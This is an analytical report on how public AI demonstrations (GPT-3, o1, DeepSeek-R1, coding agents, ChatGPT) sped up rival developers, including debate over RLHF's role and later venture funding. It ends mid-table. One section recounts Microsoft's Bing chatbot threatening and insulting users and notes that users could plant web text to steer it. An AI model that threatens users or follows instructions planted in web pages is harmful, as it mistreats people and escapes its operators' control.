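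Some of the shift may not be indirect acceleration. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI published its *scaling laws*, which describe how a language model's prediction errors fall as its developers add computing power, data and parameters. A company with models the size of GPT-2 could have read that paper and set out to build one the size of GPT-3 without seeing it demonstrated. The scaling laws are a technical finding, and Cottier's six months also covers the case in which OpenAI published neither paper. It's hard to separate idea from method here, because the method was largely to do the same thing on a larger scale.

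### Publicity and its limits

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up its imitators, ahead of donated computing power and open-source training tools. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips. They lacked only the knowledge of how useful such a model would be and how predictably larger models improve, and news could supply that. The ranking is a judgment, since Cottier found the effects of hype hard to measure and couldn't tell whether inside knowledge, the GPT-3 paper or the later excitement had influenced the two companies.

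OpenAI tried to avoid excitement about GPT-3 by writing a deliberately dull paper that discussed the model's weaknesses, and by leaving out the blog post that usually went with a major result. This worked for more than six weeks. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their eventual peak until 11 July 2020, then jumped to 36%, and peaked in the week of 19 July. By then OpenAI had given some outsiders access to the model, and they were posting examples of what it could do. The researcher Toby Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from the middle of that month and found that the most popular came from early users who showed GPT-3 writing working code.

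Restraint in the paper thus caused little delay once other people could give their own demonstrations. *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's own history, dates the group's founding to the same month, July 2020, and gives a public replication of GPT-3 as its first goal. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, who are perhaps more likely to notice a viral tweet than a dull paper. The timing and membership are some evidence against EleutherAI's claim that almost all the damage happened when the paper appeared, though the timing could be a coincidence. Rival companies didn't need Twitter to learn about GPT-3, since their researchers read OpenAI's papers anyway.

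Knowing about GPT-3 wasn't enough for smaller groups to replicate it. Every developer that succeeded had roughly $1 million to $10 million to spend on computing power, and Cottier estimated that computing made up 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries. Expertise was the next obstacle, and nearly all the successful projects had a core team of ten or more. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, independent group or very small company had publicly built a GPT-3-like model by itself in the two years after the GPT-3 paper.

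EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters because it lacked the chips to go further, not out of restraint. The cloud company CoreWeave had lent it chips for free to test the hardware, but CoreWeave's budget was limited and chips were scarce. Sid Black, a lead contributor, put the chance that the team had the skills for a full replication of GPT-3 at 40% to 50%, and Cottier thought even that was too high. A cheaper model would have been easier to imitate. Cottier estimated that Stable Diffusion, a public image generator comparable to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, cost about a thirty-sixth as much to train as GPT-3. Smaller developers caught up with DALL-E 2 much sooner than with GPT-3.

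### Diffusion cascades

Even if a company keeps its model to itself, other people gradually publish the tools, data and know-how for building another. Cottier named this process a **diffusion cascade**. He rated open-source training software as its most important driver, followed by details accumulated across research papers, then smaller open models and open datasets.

His main example is Megatron-LM, a program from the chipmaker Nvidia for training one model on many chips at once. Nvidia built it around the design of GPT-2 and first released it in September 2019. OpenAI never published the software it used for GPT-3, so Nvidia's researchers had to work out for themselves how to train at that size, and in 2021 they published what they learned. Meta, EleutherAI, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and BigScience all built on the code. BigScience was an open collaboration that trained its BLOOM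 model on a French supercomputer.

Cottier estimated how much time some of these items saved, or would have saved, so the effect of published methods can be compared with that of the idea itself. EleutherAI saved about a month by taking its training settings from the GPT-3 paper. It lost about two months because no suitable training code was available, and four weeks because there was no ready-made data. Meta, with more staff, lost only about two weeks for lack of code. He thought that none of this mattered much for Google and DeepMind. So for the companies at the frontier, nearly all of the six-month shift came from learning that a model like GPT-3 was worth building. For a volunteer group, each of these details could make a difference of a month or two, but the shortage of chips mattered more than all of them.

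A cascade also makes indirect acceleration harder to distinguish from diffusion. If Nvidia's engineers wrote better tools partly because of GPT-3's fame, then those tools are technical content that exists sooner because of a demonstration. Nobody has tried to estimate the size of this second-hand effect.

### Publication delays

OpenAI probably finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. Cottier estimated that the company could have published four months sooner, and an employee told Shevlane that the delay was one thing OpenAI could do about the risks of very advanced AI. But the same employee considered the delay too short to matter much, saying "it's months, it doesn't really count". DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for longer, about nine months by Cottier's estimate. Irving said that DeepMind kept the model, code and data private to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and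 Cottier supposed that the delay had the same motive.

If knowledge of GPT-3 sped rivals up by only six months, four months of silence is a large part of that. Each month of silence delays their reaction by a month, as long as nobody else publishes in the meantime. OpenAI's staff worried that someone else would, but Cottier doubted that a competitor was close. He thought anybody else would have taken about six months to reach the same result without the papers, so OpenAI may have published earlier than it needed to, even if it wanted to be first. DeepMind's delay in publishing Gopher must have held back the idea less, since GPT-3 had already shown that very large language models were useful, but it did keep back DeepMind's detailed lessons about training them.

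### Reasoning models after o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known *reasoning model*, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that the main technique was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens those that succeed. It published few other details and hid the model's chains of thought from users. OpenAI therefore demonstrated a new capability while revealing less about how to reproduce it than it had with GPT-3.

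Academics began imitating o1 within weeks of its release. The first part of *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), from a mainly Chinese team, appeared in October. The team considered matching o1 extremely hard with so little information, so it looked instead for a method that might lie behind it. It trained a model on whole searches for a solution, including wrong turns and corrections. With only 327 examples, this "journey learning" beat ordinary training by more than 8% on a standard set of mathematics problems. The team had copied almost nothing but the idea, and the result was a long way from o1. In December, researchers at Fudan University set out a fuller reconstruction in *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024). Its four parts are a starting model that already reasons in a human-like way, a source of rewards, a way of searching for solutions, and learning from what the search finds.

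For the second part of the *Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) took a shortcut. They put hard problems to OpenAI's o1 models, collected tens of thousands of long solutions, and trained an existing open model from Alibaba on them. Ten weeks after the release of o1-preview, the resulting model solved 13 of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 12 for o1-preview, with a similar amount of computation. A difference of one problem isn't meaningful, and the smaller o1-mini solved 21. It is more important that getting this close to o1-preview took so little skill. Huang and colleagues also believed that many of that autumn's supposed replications of o1 had used the same method without disclosing it. They warned that a model trained this way can't easily surpass the model it learns from, and that researchers who rely on the shortcut stop inventing methods of their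 own. Such imitation might even slow the field's progress a little.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came much closer to the frontier in January 2025 with its model R1. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested models from each period on the benchmarks that mattered at the time and scaled the best result to 100. R1 began 12.1 points behind the frontier, compared with a gap of 35.8 points between the leading open and closed models at the start of the previous period. An updated R1 reached the level of OpenAI's o1-preview in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release.

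It is much less clear how far o1 hastened any of this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) how several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1. It suggests a "four minute mile" effect, in which one success convinces other laboratories that they can do it too. As a parallel from biology, it cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. But by mid-2024, according to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was already publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. Like Irving's team at DeepMind in 2020, OpenAI's rivals had already started the work, and o1 gave them a reason to speed it up.

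### DeepSeek-R1 as an original

Other groups soon copied R1. DeepSeek let anybody download the trained model and described its method, but didn't release everything needed for a full reproduction. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the many replications that followed in the next three months. Some groups trained models on worked solutions, others used reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check, and they reached comparable performance with fully open data. Because these groups had the idea, most of the method and unlimited outputs from R1, we can learn very little from their speed about how much any one of the three helped.

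R1's outputs were enough to reproduce much of its ability in smaller models. DeepSeek trained several on R1's answers, and according to Epoch AI, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on competition mathematics and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of R1's text are enough for this, which is very little by the standards of language-model training.

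The best evidence that R1 also spread an idea is that some companies changed their plans. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that some of the Chinese laboratories with top benchmark scores "literally started their foundation model effort after DeepSeek", and that many Chinese companies needed only about six months to get near the best open models. Baidu, which had committed to keeping its models closed, opened one of them and cited DeepSeek as a motive. R1's demonstration increased diffusion in these cases, but the evidence doesn't show how much would have happened without it. With AI booming in 2025, some of the new Chinese laboratories would surely have started anyway, perhaps a few months later.

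### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model inside a program, the *harness*, that lets it read files, run commands and correct its own mistakes. The start-up Cognition drew a great deal of attention in March 2024 with a demonstration of its agent Devin. Anthropic made its own agent, Claude Code, generally available 14 months later, and Cloutier and colleagues regard it as the first product to get the combination of model and harness right. They add that most experts think agents became reliable only with Anthropic's model Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The idea was public for more than a year and a half before models were good enough to make it work well. It is unknown whether Devin influenced Anthropic.

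Claude Code was a different sort of demonstration because it showed rivals that customers would pay. Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown by more than $65 billion since Claude Code's general release. OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, was comparatively crude while the company was also pursuing other projects, such as a web browser. Makers of open models caught up faster after Opus 4.5 than they had after o1. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed Opus 4.5 on a set of agent benchmarks after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from its competitor Zhipu AI, passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

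Some of that speed may come from training on the originals' outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of training on answers from Claude. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, roughly 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. Epoch guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a company needs severalfold. But it doubts that distillation explains all of the speed, because an agent that works in many settings has to learn from its own trial and error, in training environments that the company must build itself. An agent's harness, and the habits users form around it, are harder to copy than a benchmark score. The SemiAnalysis team found that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the team's composite benchmark, but still preferred Fable for its daily work.

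### How far open models trail closed ones in 2026

Epoch AI has the most explicit measurement of how far open models lag behind the best models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average had been three months. Epoch warns that these figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests their makers can't see and because closed laboratories don't release everything they have.

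Other tests mostly give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in its earlier internal tests. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged the same model, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind in cyber skills in October. A gap of about half a year is a fair summary for 2026.

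Whether the gap between open and closed models is closing depends on the measure. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open models take to match an era's first closed model halves with each era. Their claim rests on three data points, and the latest is 4.8 months only if the agent era begins with Opus 4.5. If it begins with GPT-5.2, which did better on their own tests, the figure is 6 months, about 70% of the previous era's 8.5 months. Meanwhile, Epoch's average gap has risen slightly.

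Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 showed how quickly impressions of China's lag can change. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) recalls that in May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, it reports, K3 rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted Moonshot's own published results and found that K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of 35. The article also separates a backward-looking lag, the age of the closed models that an open model now equals, from a forward-looking lag, the time open models will need to equal today's best. The forward-looking lag can be longer if the leaders are speeding up.

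All these lags are measured from one release to another, but closed companies often wait before releasing a model. GPT-4 launched 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, and under Cloutier and colleagues' assumptions, Anthropic held back the model behind Fable 5 for 114 days. Measured from the end of training, the leaders' advantage is larger than these lags. But a rival can't react to a model it has never heard of, so the release is usually the right starting point for measuring indirect acceleration.

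Working out the time shift from any of these lags requires knowing how long the rival would have taken without the demonstration. The updated R1 matched o1-preview after eight and a half months. If DeepSeek would have needed ten months without o1, the demonstration sped it up by six weeks, but if it would have needed two years, the gain was more than 15 months. A short lag can mean that the demonstration had a large effect or that the rival was already close. Both can be true at once, as with Gopher, which was seven months behind GPT-3 but partly under way before it. Distillation also shortens the lag, without changing what people believe to be possible. Only Cottier tried to estimate the time shift from the lag, and his interval is 1 to 18 months.

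The effect of imitation also depends on who the imitators are. GPT-3's most important imitators, Google and DeepMind, could afford to push the frontier forward themselves, but many recent ones can't. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for such a difference. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep advancing during that time. Epoch AI found that since 2023 every model at the frontier of its capability index had come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average and never less than four. A follower's progress may therefore do little to speed up the frontier, unless its success makes the leaders spend more or gives them new methods to copy.

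## The launch of ChatGPT and the reaction of rival companies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Rival laboratories learned much less from it about what was technically possible than they did from GPT-3 or o1, because Google, DeepMind and Anthropic already had unreleased chatbots. They learned instead how many people wanted a chatbot. Safety researchers argue about this launch more than any other because RLHF, the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, came largely from colleagues who were trying to make AI safer.

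### From safety research to a product

Christiano began writing about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to control an AI system was for people to judge its actions and for engineers to train it towards the ones those people liked. He expected problems when people could no longer tell good actions from bad ones, and he mainly wanted to work on solving them. But most researchers he spoke to believed that human judgments were too expensive to train anything useful, so he first had to show that the basic method worked. He considered using judgments produced by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling, so the project was partly a demonstration from the start.

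The first systems learned simple behaviours in toy environments, and language models took longer. Christiano's 2017 prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up, and a larger team under Geoffrey Irving didn't finish its first language-model project until 2019. In *What just happened?*, Ngo quotes Irving recalling how the team dealt with models that wouldn't follow instructions: "OK, let's just make the language models stronger." Amodei also used the needs of safety research to argue for building GPT-2 and GPT-3, though Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this inside the company. Ngo finds very little in the engineering work that a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done differently. This is a serious criticism, but it also supports a defence of the safety researchers, because if the work made such good commercial sense, somebody might well have done it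 without them.

OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers (*supervised* training). The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, and the team used reinforcement learning to make it more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly. This last step took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The finished model, InstructGPT, followed instructions much more reliably than GPT-3.

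In *WebGPT*, another team (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web, quote what it found and write an answer, again using human examples and human comparisons. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers co-founder John Schulman giving reasons to regard this as alignment work, roughly because a model that can check facts should be more honest. A researcher who was on the team around that time later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At least eight of WebGPT's 18 authors appear in the acknowledgements for ChatGPT, which supports this description.

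OpenAI launched ChatGPT in a hurry. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reports that an executive told staff in mid-November 2022 to release a free chatbot within two weeks, which confused some of them because the company had spent the year preparing GPT-4. OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a research preview to collect user feedback. Its underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training early that year. *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (MIT Technology Review, 2023) cites estimates that the service reached 100 million users in January, two months after launch. Analysts at UBS couldn't recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster in 20 years.

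### What Google and Microsoft changed

Microsoft and Google both responded publicly within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch. In early February 2023, MIT Technology Review reported that Microsoft had made a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and was building OpenAI's technology into Office and Bing, and that Google had decided to fast-track a chatbot. Google announced that chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft presented the new Bing the next day. In April, Google merged its research group Google Brain with DeepMind.

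Some of this would have happened anyway. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019. In October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the two companies were reportedly discussing a further investment. Microsoft later confirmed that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, a different model from ChatGPT's, so part of the preparation probably also predates the launch. ChatGPT may have made the plan more urgent for Microsoft, but it is very unlikely to have prompted it.

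The case for an effect on Google is stronger. Google already had the researchers, the chips and a working conversational model, LaMDA, but had chosen not to release a chatbot to the public. It changed its mind little more than two months after ChatGPT launched, apparently because it feared losing users to a competitor. The immediate result was an earlier product. Whether more powerful AI also arrived sooner depends on how much Google then added to its research budget and how soon it would have spent that money anyway.

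A single case can show the order of events and, from the content and timing of companies' announcements, that one company was responding to another. It can't show how long Google would otherwise have waited, but an argument by Christiano gives a rough idea. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because the public badly underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If he is right, ChatGPT brought public attention forward by at most that long.

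That figure assumes that OpenAI would have put GPT-4 into a free or cheap chat window even without the success of ChatGPT. It might instead have sold the model to software developers, as it had done with GPT-3, and the public could then have remained unimpressed for much longer. But another company might have launched a chatbot in the meantime. Three and a half months is a reasonable central guess, though the true figure could be higher.

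### Whether RLHF made the difference

How much responsibility the safety researchers bear for this depends on why ChatGPT succeeded. Christiano mostly credited factors other than their work. OpenAI had trained the model to talk directly to ordinary users, had made it very easy to try, and had a much better base model than in 2020. He thought the effect would have been very similar if the company had used only supervised training on good dialogues. Habryka, who thought the launch had added about $10 billion to AI investment, answered that good dialogues would have been much harder to collect. He also thought that supervised training gives developers less control, for example over whether the system makes offensive remarks, which had caused earlier chatbots to fail. Christiano replied that the main problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were far weaker.

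Ngo sides with Habryka and quotes OpenAI's statement that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. He adds in brackets that this GPT-3 had gone through supervised training, but Ouyang and colleagues compared the small model with plain GPT-3, which had received no such training. If Ngo were right, RLHF would have been worth more than a hundredfold increase in size, even compared with the best alternative. His mistake is easy to make, because the chart he refers to shows how often people preferred each model to a large supervised one.

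The experiments do contain fairer comparisons between models of equal size:

| Model that used human ratings | Compared with | How often people preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | plain GPT-3 | 85% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt | 71% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 after supervised training | 73% |
| WebGPT with reinforcement learning | WebGPT after supervised training only | 58% |
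| WebGPT, best of 64 answers | WebGPT after supervised training only | 68% |

In the third row, people preferred the RLHF model almost three times as often as the supervised one. So Christiano's "nearly as well" is too generous to supervised training, at least for the uses that OpenAI tested. The comparison also doesn't depend on a few contractors' tastes. Ouyang and colleagues found that people who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. This counts against the suggestion by Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, that InstructGPT did well because OpenAI had trained it to please the people who judged it.

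The results from Nakano and colleagues support Christiano's view more. Reinforcement learning gave WebGPT only a modest advantage. The team got a larger one by generating 64 answers with the supervised model and using the reward model to select the best, and adding reinforcement learning to this method made no significant difference. The "best of 64" method needs no reinforcement learning, but it does need human ratings to train the reward model. This makes the dispute ambiguous, because a company could have dropped reinforcement learning and kept much of the benefit while still using an idea that safety researchers had helped to make practical. It would also have had to pay for 64 answers to every question, which would be expensive for a free product with millions of users.

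One reader of the original exchange guessed that the two kinds of training differ only modestly in how many good answers they produce, and that RLHF is mainly better at preventing bad ones. OpenAI likewise credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" when it launched ChatGPT. The InstructGPT tests don't support this for toxic language. The supervised model was the least toxic of the models compared, though its answers also continued the prompts least well, possibly because many were very short or broken. The evidence is better for invented facts. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as plain GPT-3 in tasks where it should have relied on a given text.

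None of these experiments measured popularity. The judges were paid contractors, the prompts came mostly from people trying out OpenAI's developer tools, and only about 8% of the prompts were chat. The public in December 2022 also had no supervised version of ChatGPT to compare with the real one. A chatbot that would have lost three out of four such comparisons could still have amazed people who had last used a much weaker system. The table provides some evidence for this. A good prompt made plain GPT-3 about as competitive with InstructGPT as supervised training did, so a skilled user could already get fairly good answers from the older model. Most people had never tried, and with ChatGPT they didn't need that skill.

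ChatGPT's reception surprised the people who built it. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Schulman says that its raw abilities hardly differed from those of earlier models but that it was more accessible, while his colleague Liam Fedus credits the conversational data. Those data were used in both the supervised training and the RLHF, so Fedus's explanation doesn't show which was responsible.

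The release history doesn't separate the effects of RLHF and the chat window either, because OpenAI released the two almost together. Its model text-davinci-002 had learned from human-written examples and from its own highly rated answers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reports that the RLHF version, text-davinci-003, came out on a Monday and ChatGPT followed on the Wednesday. Christiano thought the difference between the two davinci models was real but modest. If text-davinci-003 had been on sale for a year and attracted little attention, that would be good evidence that the chat window caused the reaction, but it was out for only two days before ChatGPT. Personal impressions don't settle the matter. One commenter had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found it unimpressive, then felt within hours of ChatGPT's release that ChatGPT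 was in a different class at dialogue.

### The evidence from Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, seems to offer a test of whether a chatbot could succeed without RLHF. It had a chat window, enormous publicity and a stronger base model than ChatGPT's. In February 2023 it threatened and insulted some users. Habryka argued that Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF and ended up with a product that wasn't commercially viable, so RLHF must have mattered a lot. Ngo made the same argument and stated as fact that Microsoft didn't use RLHF.

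Nobody outside the companies knew that at the time. Habryka was relying on the writer Gwern Branwen's inference from the chatbot's behaviour, and acknowledged that it was a guess. Another participant accepted the guess but thought that Microsoft had also done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even without RLHF. Habryka considered this plausible but was sceptical, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave Bing with much worse failures than ChatGPT.

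Bing also had a harder job than ChatGPT, which had no access to the internet. Bing read live web pages, so users could publish text online in the hope of steering it. A model can score well on ordinary tests and still fail when thousands of people try to make it misbehave.

For indirect acceleration, Sydney's quality as a product matters less than whether it put people off AI, and there is little sign that it did. Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days and kept the service running. Sydney is therefore evidence that a chatbot needs careful training to be dependable, but weaker evidence about whether a somewhat worse ChatGPT would have set off the same race. RLHF probably made ChatGPT noticeably better and may have made OpenAI more willing to open it to everyone. The free chat window and most people's lack of experience with language models contributed at least as much to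 the size of the public reaction.

### Who else could have launched first

Even if RLHF was essential, the safety researchers may have been replaceable. DeepMind was certainly close. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) introduced its chatbot Sparrow in September, two months before ChatGPT. Sparrow had learned from human feedback and could search Google for evidence before answering. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* named Sparrow as a similar system when ChatGPT was released. Anthropic had already trained Claude in spring 2022.

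Ngo objects that these competitors weren't independent. Irving, who led the work on Sparrow, had earlier run OpenAI's team for RLHF on language models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been Christiano's manager when the first RLHF project began. WebGPT is connected to the same group, since the paper thanks Christiano and Barnes for suggesting the project. Most of the people who might have launched a chatbot in OpenAI's place had therefore learned RLHF from one another, and Ngo writes that many of them defended their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Habryka had made a similar point in 2023, when he refused to count Anthropic as evidence that RLHF was inevitable.

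In a made-up example, three teams with a shared background would launch a chatbot in months 0, 2 and 4, and an unconnected company would launch one in month 18. If the first team stops, the first launch comes two months later. If only the second or only the third stops, the date of the first launch stays the same. Each team can truthfully report that its own effect is two months or less. But if the idea they share had never spread, or if all three had agreed to wait, the first launch would have come 18 months later. Replaceability is thus a fair defence for one engineer who is thinking about resigning, but a poor one for the whole group and for whoever started the line of work.

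DeepMind's history adds some support for the longer delay. Ngo cites Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, in which Irving's arrival from OpenAI tips DeepMind towards large language models against the inclinations of its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Hassabis also admitted that he had expected Sparrow to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy", and said afterwards that a real chatbot needs RLHF. Left to himself, he might not have tried it for some time. (His remark is also evidence for Habryka's side of the argument about causes, from somebody with no reason to flatter OpenAI.)

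There are two good replies to Ngo. The first is Christiano's, who thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good by himself, since he was an expert in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Habryka was unconvinced because he thought Schulman, who also cared about safety, would have left the problem alone if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted that, as he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. The second reply is that Google built LaMDA, a fluent chatbot, without RLHF and apparently without much help from this circle. In the example above, the unconnected company may have been able to launch well before month 18, and may have lacked a reason to do so rather than a method.

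Ngo's account is valuable because he knew many of the people involved. He openly treats their stated motives with suspicion, and he acknowledges his own part, including a time when he voted down a critical post for fear of alienating OpenAI. He also withdrew an accusation against Amodei after readers brought new evidence. His subject is self-deception, though, which is harder to document than where people worked. The teams' shared background is well established, but Ngo's account of what each would have done without the others is a reconstruction, as anyone's would be.

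### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

Anthropic could have launched first, but it kept Claude for safety research. It calls such choices "a balancing act". Research meant to improve safety must not hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Ngo, who is critical of the company in most respects, credits it for this decision.

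If Claude had been released in June 2022, for example, and had met the same reception as ChatGPT, the race between Google and Microsoft might have begun about five months sooner. That is probably a high estimate, because Anthropic was little known and had less computing power than OpenAI, and a first version of Claude might have impressed fewer people. Still, a few months is comparable to the entire shift in timing that Christiano's argument implies for ChatGPT, so Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back had some value by the standards of this debate.

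Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot didn't prevent the race, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT for its own reasons. Before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic had already published papers on how to train a helpful and harmless assistant with human feedback, which an experienced rival could use. Anthropic was more cautious about releasing a chatbot than about publishing the technique, which makes sense if it believed that publicity speeds up the field more than a technical paper does.

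Anthropic stopped holding Claude back in early 2023, when ChatGPT had made restraint less useful. In a comment on the forum post *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, one reader asked what purpose deploying Claude served, since it seemed only to intensify the AI race. Another recalled that the first limited release came about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, Anthropic's biggest funder, and about a month before an investment by Google, which another commenter put at $300 million. The timing fits a need for money and the official explanation equally well, and both may be true.

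Outsiders disagreed for years about what Anthropic had promised. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a later forum post, reports that Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and a funder of safety work, the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", though it says this was never a hard public commitment. Anthropic has since launched some of the most capable models in the world. In 2022 it had held back one model under particular conditions, and other companies could not know how long it would do so or whether to do the same.

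### Credit for steps not taken

OpenAI gained 100 million users by launching ChatGPT, while Anthropic's decision to wait brought it some goodwill among people who already worried about AI. In the 2026 discussion of *What just happened?*, a researcher from the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague argued that this is normal, and that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". At a retreat in early 2023, the group had discussed giving language models space to work things out, as people do on a whiteboard, and building better harnesses around them. Its members thought these were easy ways to make AI more capable, so they wrote nothing down and went back to theory. The researcher believed that publishing would have made them richer and better known. The group had trouble keeping staff and raising money until its funding improved in 2026.

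The silence may have achieved little, because chain-of-thought prompting was already public and many others were thinking about agents. But the incentive the researcher describes is real, and it also distorts the historical record. Anybody can study the launch of ChatGPT, but a decision not to give a demonstration leaves no trace unless the person who made it talks about it later, and even then the story is hard to check. Histories of indirect acceleration therefore contain many companies that went ahead and very few that held back, which makes it hard to estimate how much holding back achieves.

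Ngo replied that groups which do honour restraint will be more effective in the long run, even if they stay small because the sacrifice is too great for most people. One commenter made a more practical suggestion, that researchers publish a coded fingerprint of an idea and reveal the idea once somebody else had made it public, to prove that they had it first. Another had considered doing this with his own ideas but gave up. To show that an idea was good, he would have had to write it out in detail and perhaps run experiments, which was too much work for something he never meant to use.

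## Statistical studies of venture capital and new companies

Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, number in the thousands, and founders start millions of companies every year. Economists can therefore compare the firms and companies that ChatGPT affected strongly with those it affected less. By contrast, a study of ChatGPT's effect on Google has only one company to examine.

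These comparisons are evidence of indirect acceleration only if money and founders moved towards AI, ChatGPT caused the move, and enough of the money reached frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models). Funding records alone can establish only that the money moved.

### Funding for AI companies since 2022

Private companies use the platform Carta to track who owns their shares. In the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch, AI start-ups on Carta raised $754 million in Series A rounds, usually a start-up's first large investment. Dowd (2023), in *It's been a tough year to raise VC*, reports that this was 58% more than in the previous quarter, while other start-ups raised just under $2.1 billion, 54% less. AI's share of the money rose from 10% to 27%. Most of that rise came from the drop in other start-ups' funding, which fell by about $2.5 billion while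 AI funding grew by about $280 million. If the other start-ups had raised as much as before, AI's share would have reached only about 14%.

Across the whole market, the evidence that AI attracted extra money is weaker. Tech Brew's *AI is gobbling up a bigger slice* (2023) cites figures from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, in which AI's share of American venture capital averaged 12% from 2018 to 2022 and rose to 26% in 2023. But venture funding in North America had halved in the first half of that year, so the amount going to AI may hardly have changed. Crunchbase also counts companies that do much else besides AI, and its news editor thought some firms might be giving more publicity to AI they had long used, which means a company can be counted as an AI company just by changing how it describes itself.

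According to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), which uses data from the analysis company CB Insights, investors worldwide put $698.3 billion into venture deals in the first nine months of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. AI companies received $495.5 billion of it, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier. These figures imply that other companies raised roughly $200 billion, up from perhaps $170 billion, so this time their funding didn't fall as AI funding grew.

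The table shows how AI's share has changed. The Star's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025) and Rzeczpospolita's *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku* (2026) give Crunchbase's worldwide figures. The Straits Times' *AI driving up innovation investment, says UN* (2026) gives those of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency.

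| Period | Market | AI's share | Data | Reported by |
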